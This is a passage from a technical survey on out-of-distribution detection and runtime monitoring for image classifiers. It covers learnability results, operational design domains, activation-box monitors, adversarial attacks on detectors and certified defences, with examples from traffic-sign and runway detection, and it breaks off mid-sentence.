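They call a pair of distributions, one for normal inputs and one for anomalies, together with the rate at which the two mix, a domain $D$. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ normal inputs and returns a rule that classifies normal inputs and flags anomalies. The risk $R_D$ is the rule's average loss on the mixture. Detection is learnable for a given set of domains if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best rule in a permitted set $\mathcal{H}$, for every domain in the set:

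$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0 \text{ as } n\to\infty$$

The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must be the same for all the domains. In ordinary classification, such results can hold for every possible distribution, but Fang and colleagues prove that anomaly detection is not learnable if normal and anomalous inputs may overlap, whether one measures success by risk or by AUROC.

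Suppose, for example, that 10% of normal inputs fall in some region, and half of all inputs at runtime are anomalous. In the first case, every anomaly falls in that region, so the best rule rejects everything there and makes errors on 5% of all inputs. In the second, every anomaly falls far from the normal data, so the best rule accepts the region and makes no errors. The normal data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on normal data, however much of it there is, has to treat the region the same way in both. If it rejects the region, its error rate in the second case is 5 percentage points above the best possible. If it accepts the region, its error rate in the first case is 45 points above the best possible.

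Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, for instance when the permitted rules have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. They also prove that, for fully connected neural networks and without overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical use.

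A second, more realistic condition is that there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data. Detection is then learnable exactly when the set of permitted rules satisfies a "compatibility condition". The paper concludes that image detectors can succeed when anomalies differ clearly from normal images in both meaning and style (the far-OOD case), and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally. It also derives conditions that support softmax and energy scores. This is probably the closest there is to a theoretical defence of those scores, but it predates the critique by Li and colleagues and does not cover the near-OOD images on which the scores fail.

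Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the picture less bleak after relaxing one requirement. The definition used by Fang and colleagues is uniform, meaning that one sample size must suffice for every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still has to stop and return a good rule, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the distribution it faces, with no common limit. Their results depend on what one assumes about the two distributions:

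| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates them | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth (Hölder continuous) | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
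| No overlap, and the normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible, even if the region has a bounded diameter |

The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The positive results come from a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if it could not be an anomaly in any domain that fits the sample. With a gap of $\tau$, this procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ that accepts every input within $\tau$ of some training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill in the normal region. A limited number of examples can fill a bounded region, so one sample size can then serve for all domains.

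The guarantee holds only if the engineers know $\tau$ and the gap exists in the space where the guard measures distance. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no clear gap between cats and dogs in its features. There may be a gap between the raw images, but the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

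## Preconditions on operating conditions and internal activations

Anomaly scores such as energy or Mahalanobis distance reduce an image to one number, so an alarm gives an engineer little to investigate. A guard can instead check a list of conditions. Engineers can write these conditions, such as limits on altitude or daylight, or an algorithm can derive them from the training data or the network's weights.

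### Limits on operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The French transport directorate DGITM (2022) quotes two definitions for road vehicles. SAE J3016, an engineering standard, lists environmental, geographic and time limits, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires that, within the declared boundaries, the system pose no unreasonable risk to the driver, passengers or other road users.

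ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even though no component has failed, such as low sun dazzling a camera. One of its remedies is to restrict where or when a function operates. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of the part that contains the machine-learning model. "Daylight landings" might be enough for the system, but the ODD needs enough detail to guide the choice of training images, such as a range of sun angles. Engineers then use the same ODD to monitor the data in service. EASA regards a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for good data sets. It presents the paper as preparation for future rules, not as a definitive way to comply.

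The rules are not yet final. Proposed Issue 03 of the paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the boundaries of the operational domain are and how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

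Dario and colleagues define an ODD for an aircraft that locates the runway with a camera. It has four clauses: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the aircraft is landing in clear daylight. The cone limits six quantities. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and a lateral path within 4 degrees of straight, with roll and yaw within 10 degrees of zero and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can supply all six, so the guard needs only twelve comparisons.

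Rules like these are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify, as Dario and colleagues point out. But a guard can check only what its sensors measure. Their dataset had no weather information, so the guard in their experiment checked the cone and ignored the other clauses. The limits also describe flight conditions, which may not match the conditions where the network has trouble. Even the training data may not match the ODD. Only 64% of the 12,212 public training images lay inside the cone, although the dataset was built for runway detection. The team discarded the rest before training.

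### Boxes around activations

The landing cone amounts to a six-dimensional box, with a lower and an upper limit on each quantity. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020) builds the same kind of box for a network's neurons, with limits taken from the training data instead of set by an engineer.

To build such a monitor for the sign classifier, engineers run familiar images through the finished network and keep those that it classifies correctly. For every 80 sign among them, they record the activations of the neurons in one layer near the output. If $X$ is the set of these activation vectors, the box around it is

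$$B(X) = \{\,z : a_i \le z_i \le b_i \text{ for every neuron } i\,\}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the smallest and largest values of neuron $i$ in $X$. They repeat this for each class. When the network later reports an 80 sign, the guard checks whether the new activations lie inside the box for 80 signs, and raises an alarm if they don't. For $n$ neurons, the guard stores $2n$ numbers per box and needs no bank of training images.

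*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five training inputs. Three inputs produce low values in the first neuron, with activations of (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The other two produce low values in the second, with activations of (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). Across all five, the first neuron ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0. If an unfamiliar image produced (0.8, 0.9), the guard would accept it because both values are within range, even though the two neurons were never high together in training.

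Smaller boxes fix this. A clustering algorithm puts the first three inputs in one group and the last two in another, and each group gets its own box:

| Box | First neuron | Second neuron | Contains (0.8, 0.9)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes |
| First three inputs | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | No |
| Last two inputs | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | No |

The two small boxes together cover an eighth of the large one's area, and the guard now rejects the unfamiliar image.

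Giving each cluster its own box also causes the guard to reject more images that resemble the training data. If a class has 1,000 training images, a new image of the same kind has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any given neuron. With 100 neurons that varied independently, about 18% of such images would fall outside the box on at least one neuron. Splitting the training images into three equal clusters would raise that to about 45%. Real neurons tend to vary together, which lowers both figures, but splitting still increases these rejections. Engineers usually compensate by enlarging the boxes by some factor.

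*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes a less brittle test. It fits a bell curve to each neuron's values and takes the interval that should contain about 95% of them, so that one odd training image cannot stretch the limits. The guard raises an alarm if too few neurons have values inside their intervals. This version computes the intervals separately for each cluster. An older monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019) records only whether each neuron is active, not its value, and accepts patterns close to ones it has stored.

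Wu and colleagues add boxes around the activations of inputs that the network misclassified. The guard accepts activations that lie only in a box of correct predictions, labels those in both kinds of box "uncertain", and rejects the rest. Designers can also check how much the two kinds of box overlap before deployment. If the overlap is large and shrinking the boxes doesn't remove it, the layer does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, and the designers should monitor another layer or improve the network.

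### Conditions inferred from the weights

Another way to obtain preconditions is to work backwards from a required condition on the output. Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees the required output condition. If a program adds 1 to $x$ and the result must be at most 10, the weakest precondition is $x \le 9$. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks with a tool called DeepInfer.

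DeepInfer starts with a requirement on the network's output, such as $y \ge 0.95$, and inverts the last layer to get a condition on that layer's input. This condition becomes the requirement on the layer before, and so on back to the network's input. For example, a single neuron might have output $y = \sigma(2x + 1)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Requiring $y \ge 0.95$ then means $2x + 1 \ge \ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, so $x \ge 0.97$.

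With several inputs, the exact condition can no longer be written as a separate limit on each input. For example, both (3, 0) and (0, 3) satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$, but no pair of separate limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is equivalent to that requirement. DeepInfer still computes one limit per input, using the least-squares inverse $(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}$ of each layer's weights $W$. Its published rules also subtract the bias after inverting the weights instead of before. In the single-neuron example, this gives $x \ge 0.47$, which allows outputs as low as 0.87. The inferred conditions can therefore serve as indicators, but meeting them does not guarantee the required output.

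Perhaps for this reason, DeepInfer compares violations in new data with a threshold instead of rejecting an input for one violation. To set the threshold, it counts how often validation data violate the condition on each feature and averages the counts. A small decision tree then labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 small networks on tables of numbers about diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and credit applicants. For the high-accuracy networks they report a recall of 0.98, against 0.59 for an earlier tool. But recall here is the share of correct predictions that the guard accepts, and a guard that accepts everything has a recall of 1. For safety, the share of wrong predictions that it accepts matters more, and this exceeded 80% for 24 of the 29 networks. With one diabetes network, the guard accepted 151 of 153 predictions, including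 33 of the 34 wrong ones. (Another table in the paper has 43 of the same 153 predictions labelled incorrect, so the counts themselves are in some doubt.)

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions, apparently calculated from each network's totals. The bank data, with 2,116 test cases, naturally produced more violations and more errors than the diabetes data, with 153. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a violation marks an individual prediction as wrong.

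This approach has an advantage over boxes because an expert can judge whether a limit on a patient's age is reasonable, but not whether a limit on a neuron is. The advantage is lost with images, since a limit on one pixel means nothing by itself. Ahmed and colleagues suggest first extracting features from an image and then inferring conditions on those, but they tested only tables of numbers and fully connected networks.

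### Contracts on library calls

Some preconditions are much easier to state because they concern the software around the model. Programs use machine-learning libraries by calling the functions in their application programming interfaces (APIs). In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) extracted 413 contracts for such functions from posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow about the popular libraries TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch.

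Programmers most often needed checks on a single argument or on the order of calls. For example, a program must call `fit`, which trains a model, before it calls `predict`. Other contracts link an argument to the shape of the data. A common image-processing layer has a setting for whether the colour channels come before or after the height and width, which must match the images.

Checking such contracts is worthwhile partly because a violation doesn't always crash the program. Khairunnesa and colleagues note that the program may instead run slowly or return statistically invalid results, which an engineer could easily blame on a bad model. They also found that the commonly violated contracts belong to early stages of the machine-learning pipeline, where a check can stop the fault before it spreads.

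Suppose the sign classifier expects images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels and brightness values from 0 to 1. A contract can reject a greyscale image, a text string or brightness values that run up to 255. It can't detect swapped red and blue channels, because the type, shape and range are still correct. It also accepts a picture of a shoe or an adversarial image in the same format. Khairunnesa and colleagues studied misuse of the libraries and did not address the reliability of the models.

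### Errors instead of anomalies

A guard can comply with its own conditions perfectly and still reject the wrong images, so designers have to decide what it is supposed to detect. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors for the operating domain, for OOD inputs and for inputs outside the model's scope. Two readings of an 80 sign show how the right verdicts differ:

| Monitor | Question | Foggy sign, read correctly | Clear, familiar sign, misread |
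|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Do the stated conditions hold? | Reject if the ODD excludes fog | Accept |
| OOD | Does the input fit the training distribution? | Reject if the training data had no such fog | Accept |
| Out-of-model-scope | Is this model's answer wrong? | Accept | Reject |

The last row follows the definition that Guérin and colleagues gave in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

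$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{\,x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\,\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others. The inputs it should reject depend on the model, so retraining the sign classifier changes them even if the roads and the ODD stay the same. This standard is also demanding. With two classes, a perfect monitor would solve the task by itself, since rejecting one label would identify the other.

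OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting model errors, according to Dario and colleagues' summary of findings by Guérin's team. Networks handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. They would still test each kind of threat separately, because a monitor may catch the errors caused by one and miss those caused by another.

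To test how well their activation monitors caught misclassifications, Hashemi and colleagues excluded unfamiliar images that the network had classified correctly, included familiar images that it had misclassified, and set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified familiar images triggered an alarm. A guard that raised alarms at random would then catch 10% of the errors. On familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, the monitor caught 21.7% of the errors with three clusters per class but only 5.2% without clusters, worse than chance. On German traffic signs, it caught 49.9% with clusters and 21.7% without.

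A monitor can catch half of the misread familiar signs, even though the images resemble the training data, because it compares activations only with those of correctly read signs of the predicted class. For example, when the network mistakes a clean 30 sign for an 80, the activations can be unusual for an 80.

Clustering did not help every method. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance caught 24.2% of the CIFAR-10 errors without clustering and 16.2% with three clusters, perhaps because its covariance matrix already records which neurons vary together. The results also support testing threats separately, since the clustered monitor caught 97% of the errors on traffic signs with altered contrast but only 39% of those on blurred ones.

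### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on another 1,458 images of 5 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A detection was valid only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of the area they covered together.

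The operating-domain monitor checked the six limits of the landing cone. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training set. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, the team drew boxes around the network's logits for correct detections. The results, as percentages of all test images, were:

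| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Operating domain and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Operating domain and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

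Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors. The OOD monitor rejected 20% of the images that the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have worked almost as well. The operating-domain monitor was little better, at 23% and 20%, but its purpose is to keep the aircraft within conditions that the engineers have tested, whether or not the network is right outside them. The out-of-model-scope monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct detections.

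Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors. Their separate gains add up to 12.7% of all images, and the combination achieved 9.7%, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. Three statistically independent monitors with the same individual detection rates would have caught about 10.2%, so these overlapped slightly more than expected by chance. The combination also rejected 39% of the images that the network had got right. Among the images that passed, the error rate was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any guard. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

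In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with excess brightness, defocus blur, a frosted-glass effect, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. They left out the operating-domain monitor because these changes did not affect the recorded position. With medium defocus blur, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. In the densest fog, the network still detected the runway correctly in 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those. The researchers accept rejecting correctly processed images in such conditions because the conditions are rare. Fog is also outside their ODD, so a visibility sensor could have justified the same rejections. But with the medium frosted-glass effect, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because the effect changed the four image properties too little.

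The box monitor was the best predictor of errors on unaltered images but failed badly on some of the altered ones. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor caught 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the images that the network got right. Noise changes the activations that the monitor examines, so Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitor only on images that have already passed the OOD check.

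Neither experiment included adversarial images. Dario and colleagues assign these to the out-of-model-scope monitor because a slightly perturbed image can satisfy the ODD and still resemble the training data. Ferreira and colleagues expect such images to fool general-purpose monitors and call for monitors dedicated to detecting them.

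## Attacks that fool out-of-distribution detectors

Most anomaly scores are computed from the same network that classifies the image, and they change gradually as the pixels change. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute how changing each pixel affects the score and run projected gradient descent on the score instead of the classifier's loss.

### Two directions

An attacker may want the guard to accept an unfamiliar image or to reject a normal one. With an anomaly score $g$, the two problems are

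$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)\ \text{ for unfamiliar } x, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)\ \text{ for normal } x$$

Either attack succeeds once the score crosses the guard's threshold. Getting an unfamiliar image accepted can be easier than fooling both the classifier and the guard on a normal one, because the unfamiliar image has no correct label and any confident answer is enough.

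*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses driving examples to illustrate two kinds of attack. If an attacker makes a foggy road look normal to the detector, the car keeps its speed when it should slow down. If the attacker makes a clear road look anomalous, the car slows down for no reason. The harm in the second case depends on the system's fallback.

One attack on softmax-based scores uses projected gradient descent to make the network's probabilities more even, so the input looks anomalous to the detector, or more sharply peaked, so it looks normal. The attack starts from a random point within a perturbation budget of 8/255 and takes 40 steps of 0.5/255.

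Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC after the attack. Random guessing gives 0.5, but an attacker can push the AUROC close to 0, where the detector ranks almost every pair of images in the wrong order. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that a guard that rejects everything also has an AUROC of 0.5, so a detector that scores lower under attack has little practical value.

### How far the scores fall

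In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors on eleven image datasets, including small photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, factory products and medical scans. They typically treated one class as normal and the others as anomalies. The attack perturbed both normal and anomalous images, by up to 8/255 per pixel for small images and 2/255 for larger ones, and took 1,000 gradient steps from each of ten random starts. It cut the average AUROC of EXOE, a detector built on a large model that connects images with text, from 0.865 to 0.003. Four other undefended detectors scored between 0.008 and 0.037 under attack. The paper's proposed defence, also called RODEO, scored 0.837 without the attack and 0.635 under it.

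Perturbing both familiar and unfamiliar images effectively doubles the perturbation budget, but perturbing only one kind is enough to defeat an unprotected detector. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues perturbed only the unfamiliar images, the detection performance of a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure fell from 0.906 to 0.002 on images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

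Tests can miss this weakness if the attack doesn't target the detector's score. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used five attacks from a standard toolbox, all designed to change the predicted class. Under one of them, the detection performance of Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.97 to 0.74. Their own defence, a form of adversarial training that needs no outliers, averaged 0.95 across clean images and the five attacks. This is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack on the nearest-neighbour distance it uses as its score.

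### A robust classifier with a fragile detector

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its label when someone perturbs a normal image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show that this need not protect the anomaly score. The inputs are points, and an attacker may move each coordinate by up to 1.5:

| Group | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
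| Class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| Outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
| Outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

The horizontal axis separates the two classes even after the worst permitted move, so a robust classifier exists. The detector needs another boundary, between class 0 and the outliers to its left. Suppose this boundary is a vertical line and the guard rejects everything to the left of it. An attacker can move a point of class 0 left as far as −1.5 and an outlier right as far as −2.5, so only a line between those two values withstands both attacks. A line at −3.5 sorts all the unperturbed points correctly and never rejects a point of class 0, perturbed or not, but it accepts an outlier that moves from −4 to −2.5. Adversarial training on the two classes does not favor a line at −2 over one at −3.5.

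The team trained a small network in four ways, always including unperturbed outliers. Adding perturbed points of one kind, either class points or outliers, protected only that kind. The network resisted attacks on both kinds only when its training included perturbed versions of both.

The separation is less complete with photographs. The team compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with nearly equal robust accuracy, 48.0% and 47.1%. One was trained only on perturbed normal images, and the other was also trained on outliers, with and without perturbations. When the attacker perturbed unfamiliar images, the classifier trained without outliers had an average AUROC of 0.61 over six datasets, and the one trained with them had 0.78. So some robustness carries over from the classifier to the detector, but classifiers with similar robust accuracy can have detectors that differ greatly in robustness.

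### Training on perturbed outliers

ATOM, an early defence, gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and perturbs some of the training outliers to make them look normal. ALOE perturbs the normal images as well. It takes the outlier-exposure loss and puts a worst-case perturbation inside each term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'+\delta),u)\Big]$$

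HALO instead trains on the unperturbed images and adds a penalty whenever a perturbation changes the network's output, for both normal images and outliers. A further term uses normal images with twice the perturbation and labels them as an ordinary network labels the same images at the standard strength. This discourages the network from keeping its output constant well beyond the perturbation budget, because that would lower accuracy.

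Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested these methods with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255. The AUROCs on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the six sets of unfamiliar images for most of the methods, were:

| Training | No attack | Attack on normal images | Attack on unfamiliar images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Perturbed normal images only | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
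| ATOM | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ALOE | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HALO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

ATOM offers almost no protection to normal images, which it never perturbs in training. ALOE perturbs both normal images and outliers in training, yet it did worse than training without outliers, so perturbing both is not enough by itself. HALO did best under every attack, but it was no better than guessing when the attack perturbed both normal images and outliers.

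These networks use no randomness at runtime, so an attack does not have to account for it, but the attack can still be too weak to reveal how vulnerable they are. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found ATOM and an older method, ACET, much less robust than published tests had suggested. Training on perturbed outliers flattens the network's confidence around them, sometimes so completely that the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent cannot make progress. Meinke et al. therefore started their attack from several points, including a low-contrast copy of the image, and added a search that needs no gradients. With perturbations limited to 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.22 for their retrained ATOM and 0.04 for their ACET.

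HALO has undergone some of these checks. A gradient-free search and images crafted against another detector did less damage than the main attack, and tripling the number of attack steps barely changed the results. Its scores under attack are still upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

HALO's protection also makes it perform worse when there is no attack. Its average AUROC over the six datasets was then 0.91, compared with 0.97 for plain outlier exposure. It classified about 84% of normal images correctly, while Meinke and colleagues got 95% from ordinary training of the same type of network.

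HALO's results look much better on the German traffic signs. It scored 0.998 without an attack and 0.94 with perturbations in both directions, while outlier exposure fell from 0.99 to 0.004. But the unfamiliar images were pictures of textures, which look nothing like signs. Perturbed images of unfamiliar signs, such as a Norwegian moose sign, would be a harder test. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, HALO averaged 0.77 without an attack, 0.52 with an attack in either direction and 0.30 with attacks in both. Using only 25 of the 100 classes helped little, so the number of classes does not explain the drop.

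### Choosing better outliers

Mirzaei and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training outliers that look too different from the normal data. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, anomalies at runtime follow the same curve centred on 4, and an attacker can move any input by 1. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker can cause 16% of inputs of each kind to be misclassified. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the attacker can cause only 2% of normal inputs but half of the anomalies to be misclassified.

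RODEO generates outliers that lie close to the normal data. For a normal class such as "screw", it looks up related words such as "nail" and adds descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". It partly obscures a real picture of a screw with noise, then uses an image generator to remove the noise while steering the picture towards one of these descriptions. After discarding images that still match the original class too closely, RODEO trains a classifier on perturbed versions of both the normal and the generated images.

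Generating outliers for training helps more when ready-made ones fit the data poorly. On CIFAR-10, AUROC under attack was 0.70 with generated outliers and 0.69 with ImageNet pictures. On head CT scans, it was 0.69 with generated outliers and 0.01 with ImageNet pictures, presumably because training on ordinary photographs does little to help a network recognize unusual scans.

Two stronger attack suites, one of which adapts its search to each image, left RODEO's average almost unchanged, at 0.638 and 0.626. But RODEO failed on two of the datasets in that average, scoring 0.34 on house numbers and 0.15 on factory products. It also gave up some performance on clean inputs, where it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.90 for the best unprotected detector tested, and scored 0.874 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.996 for EXOE.

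### Proved limits on confidence

An attack can show that a detector fails, but it can't prove that a detector is robust. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proves an upper bound on a network's confidence across all perturbations of an unfamiliar image within the perturbation budget. The proof uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value.

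Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2a-b)$ from two pixels, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The neuron's largest value is $2(0.6)-0.2 = 1.0$ and its smallest is $2(0.4)-0.4 = 0.4$. The method repeats this calculation through the network, using each layer's intervals as inputs to the next, until it reaches the logits. The resulting bounds are always valid but can be much too wide, because the method assumes all neurons can take their worst values at once, even if no single image could produce them all.

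At the end, the method has an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on each difference $z_k - z_l$ between two logits, which gives a limit on the top probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_k\, p_k(x+\delta)\ \le\ \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

The GOOD training method lowers the provable limit on a network's confidence under small pixel changes for a large set of outliers. For one picture of a chimpanzee, provably no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence in any class above 22.7%.

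Computing AUROC with each unfamiliar image's confidence set to its proved upper limit gives a guaranteed AUROC, which no attack within the budget can lower on those test images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, enforcing the limit on every training outlier gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.54, but the AUROC without an attack was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for ordinary training. Some of the training outliers showed CIFAR-10 classes, so the network could satisfy the limit only by lowering its confidence on normal images too. Enforcing the limit on only the easiest 80% of outliers gave an AUROC of 0.86 without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.42.

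Easier problems allow much stronger guarantees. A network for house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.98 against CIFAR-10 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. But a digit classifier shown handwritten letters had an AUROC of 0.99 without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of only 0.03 with a budget of 0.3.

Interval limits become too wide in deep networks, so GOOD needs fairly shallow ones, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 90%. Meinke and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the classifier alone and proving limits for a small second network. This network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is normal. Their method, ProoD, combines it with the classifier's probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ over $K$ classes:

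$$\hat p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,p(y\mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\hat p(y\mid x+\delta) \le \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} q(x+\delta) + \frac1K$$

If the second network provably keeps $q$ at or below 0.2 around an unfamiliar sign, none of the 43 classes can get a final probability above about 0.22, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output. Training the classifier with outlier exposure usually keeps its confidence low on unperturbed outliers.

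This barely reduces performance in normal use. ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01% for ordinary training, and its AUROC on house numbers was 0.98 without an attack. The team's strongest combination of attacks lowered the AUROC to 0.541. The guaranteed minimum was 0.533, so a better attack within the budget of 0.01 could lower it by at most another 0.008.

The guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is barely above guessing, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the guaranteed values were all below 0.23. For a guard, performance at the chosen threshold matters more than AUROC. Meinke and colleagues found that at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, no method, including their own, could guarantee a useful limit on the share of perturbed anomalies that get through. The proofs also don't cover perturbed normal images, so an attacker can still make the guard reject a genuine 80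 sign.

### Median scores under random noise

The defences described so far require training a network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduced ROSS, which works with an existing classifier and score. ROSS makes 25 copies of the input, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and scores them all. Here a high score means "normal". ROSS then computes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, the typical distance of the 25 scores from $m$. The idea is that scores of unfamiliar images vary more under noise.

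A steady score can also be steadily low, so ROSS rewards stability only above $S_{95}$, the value that the medians of 95% of held-out normal images exceed:

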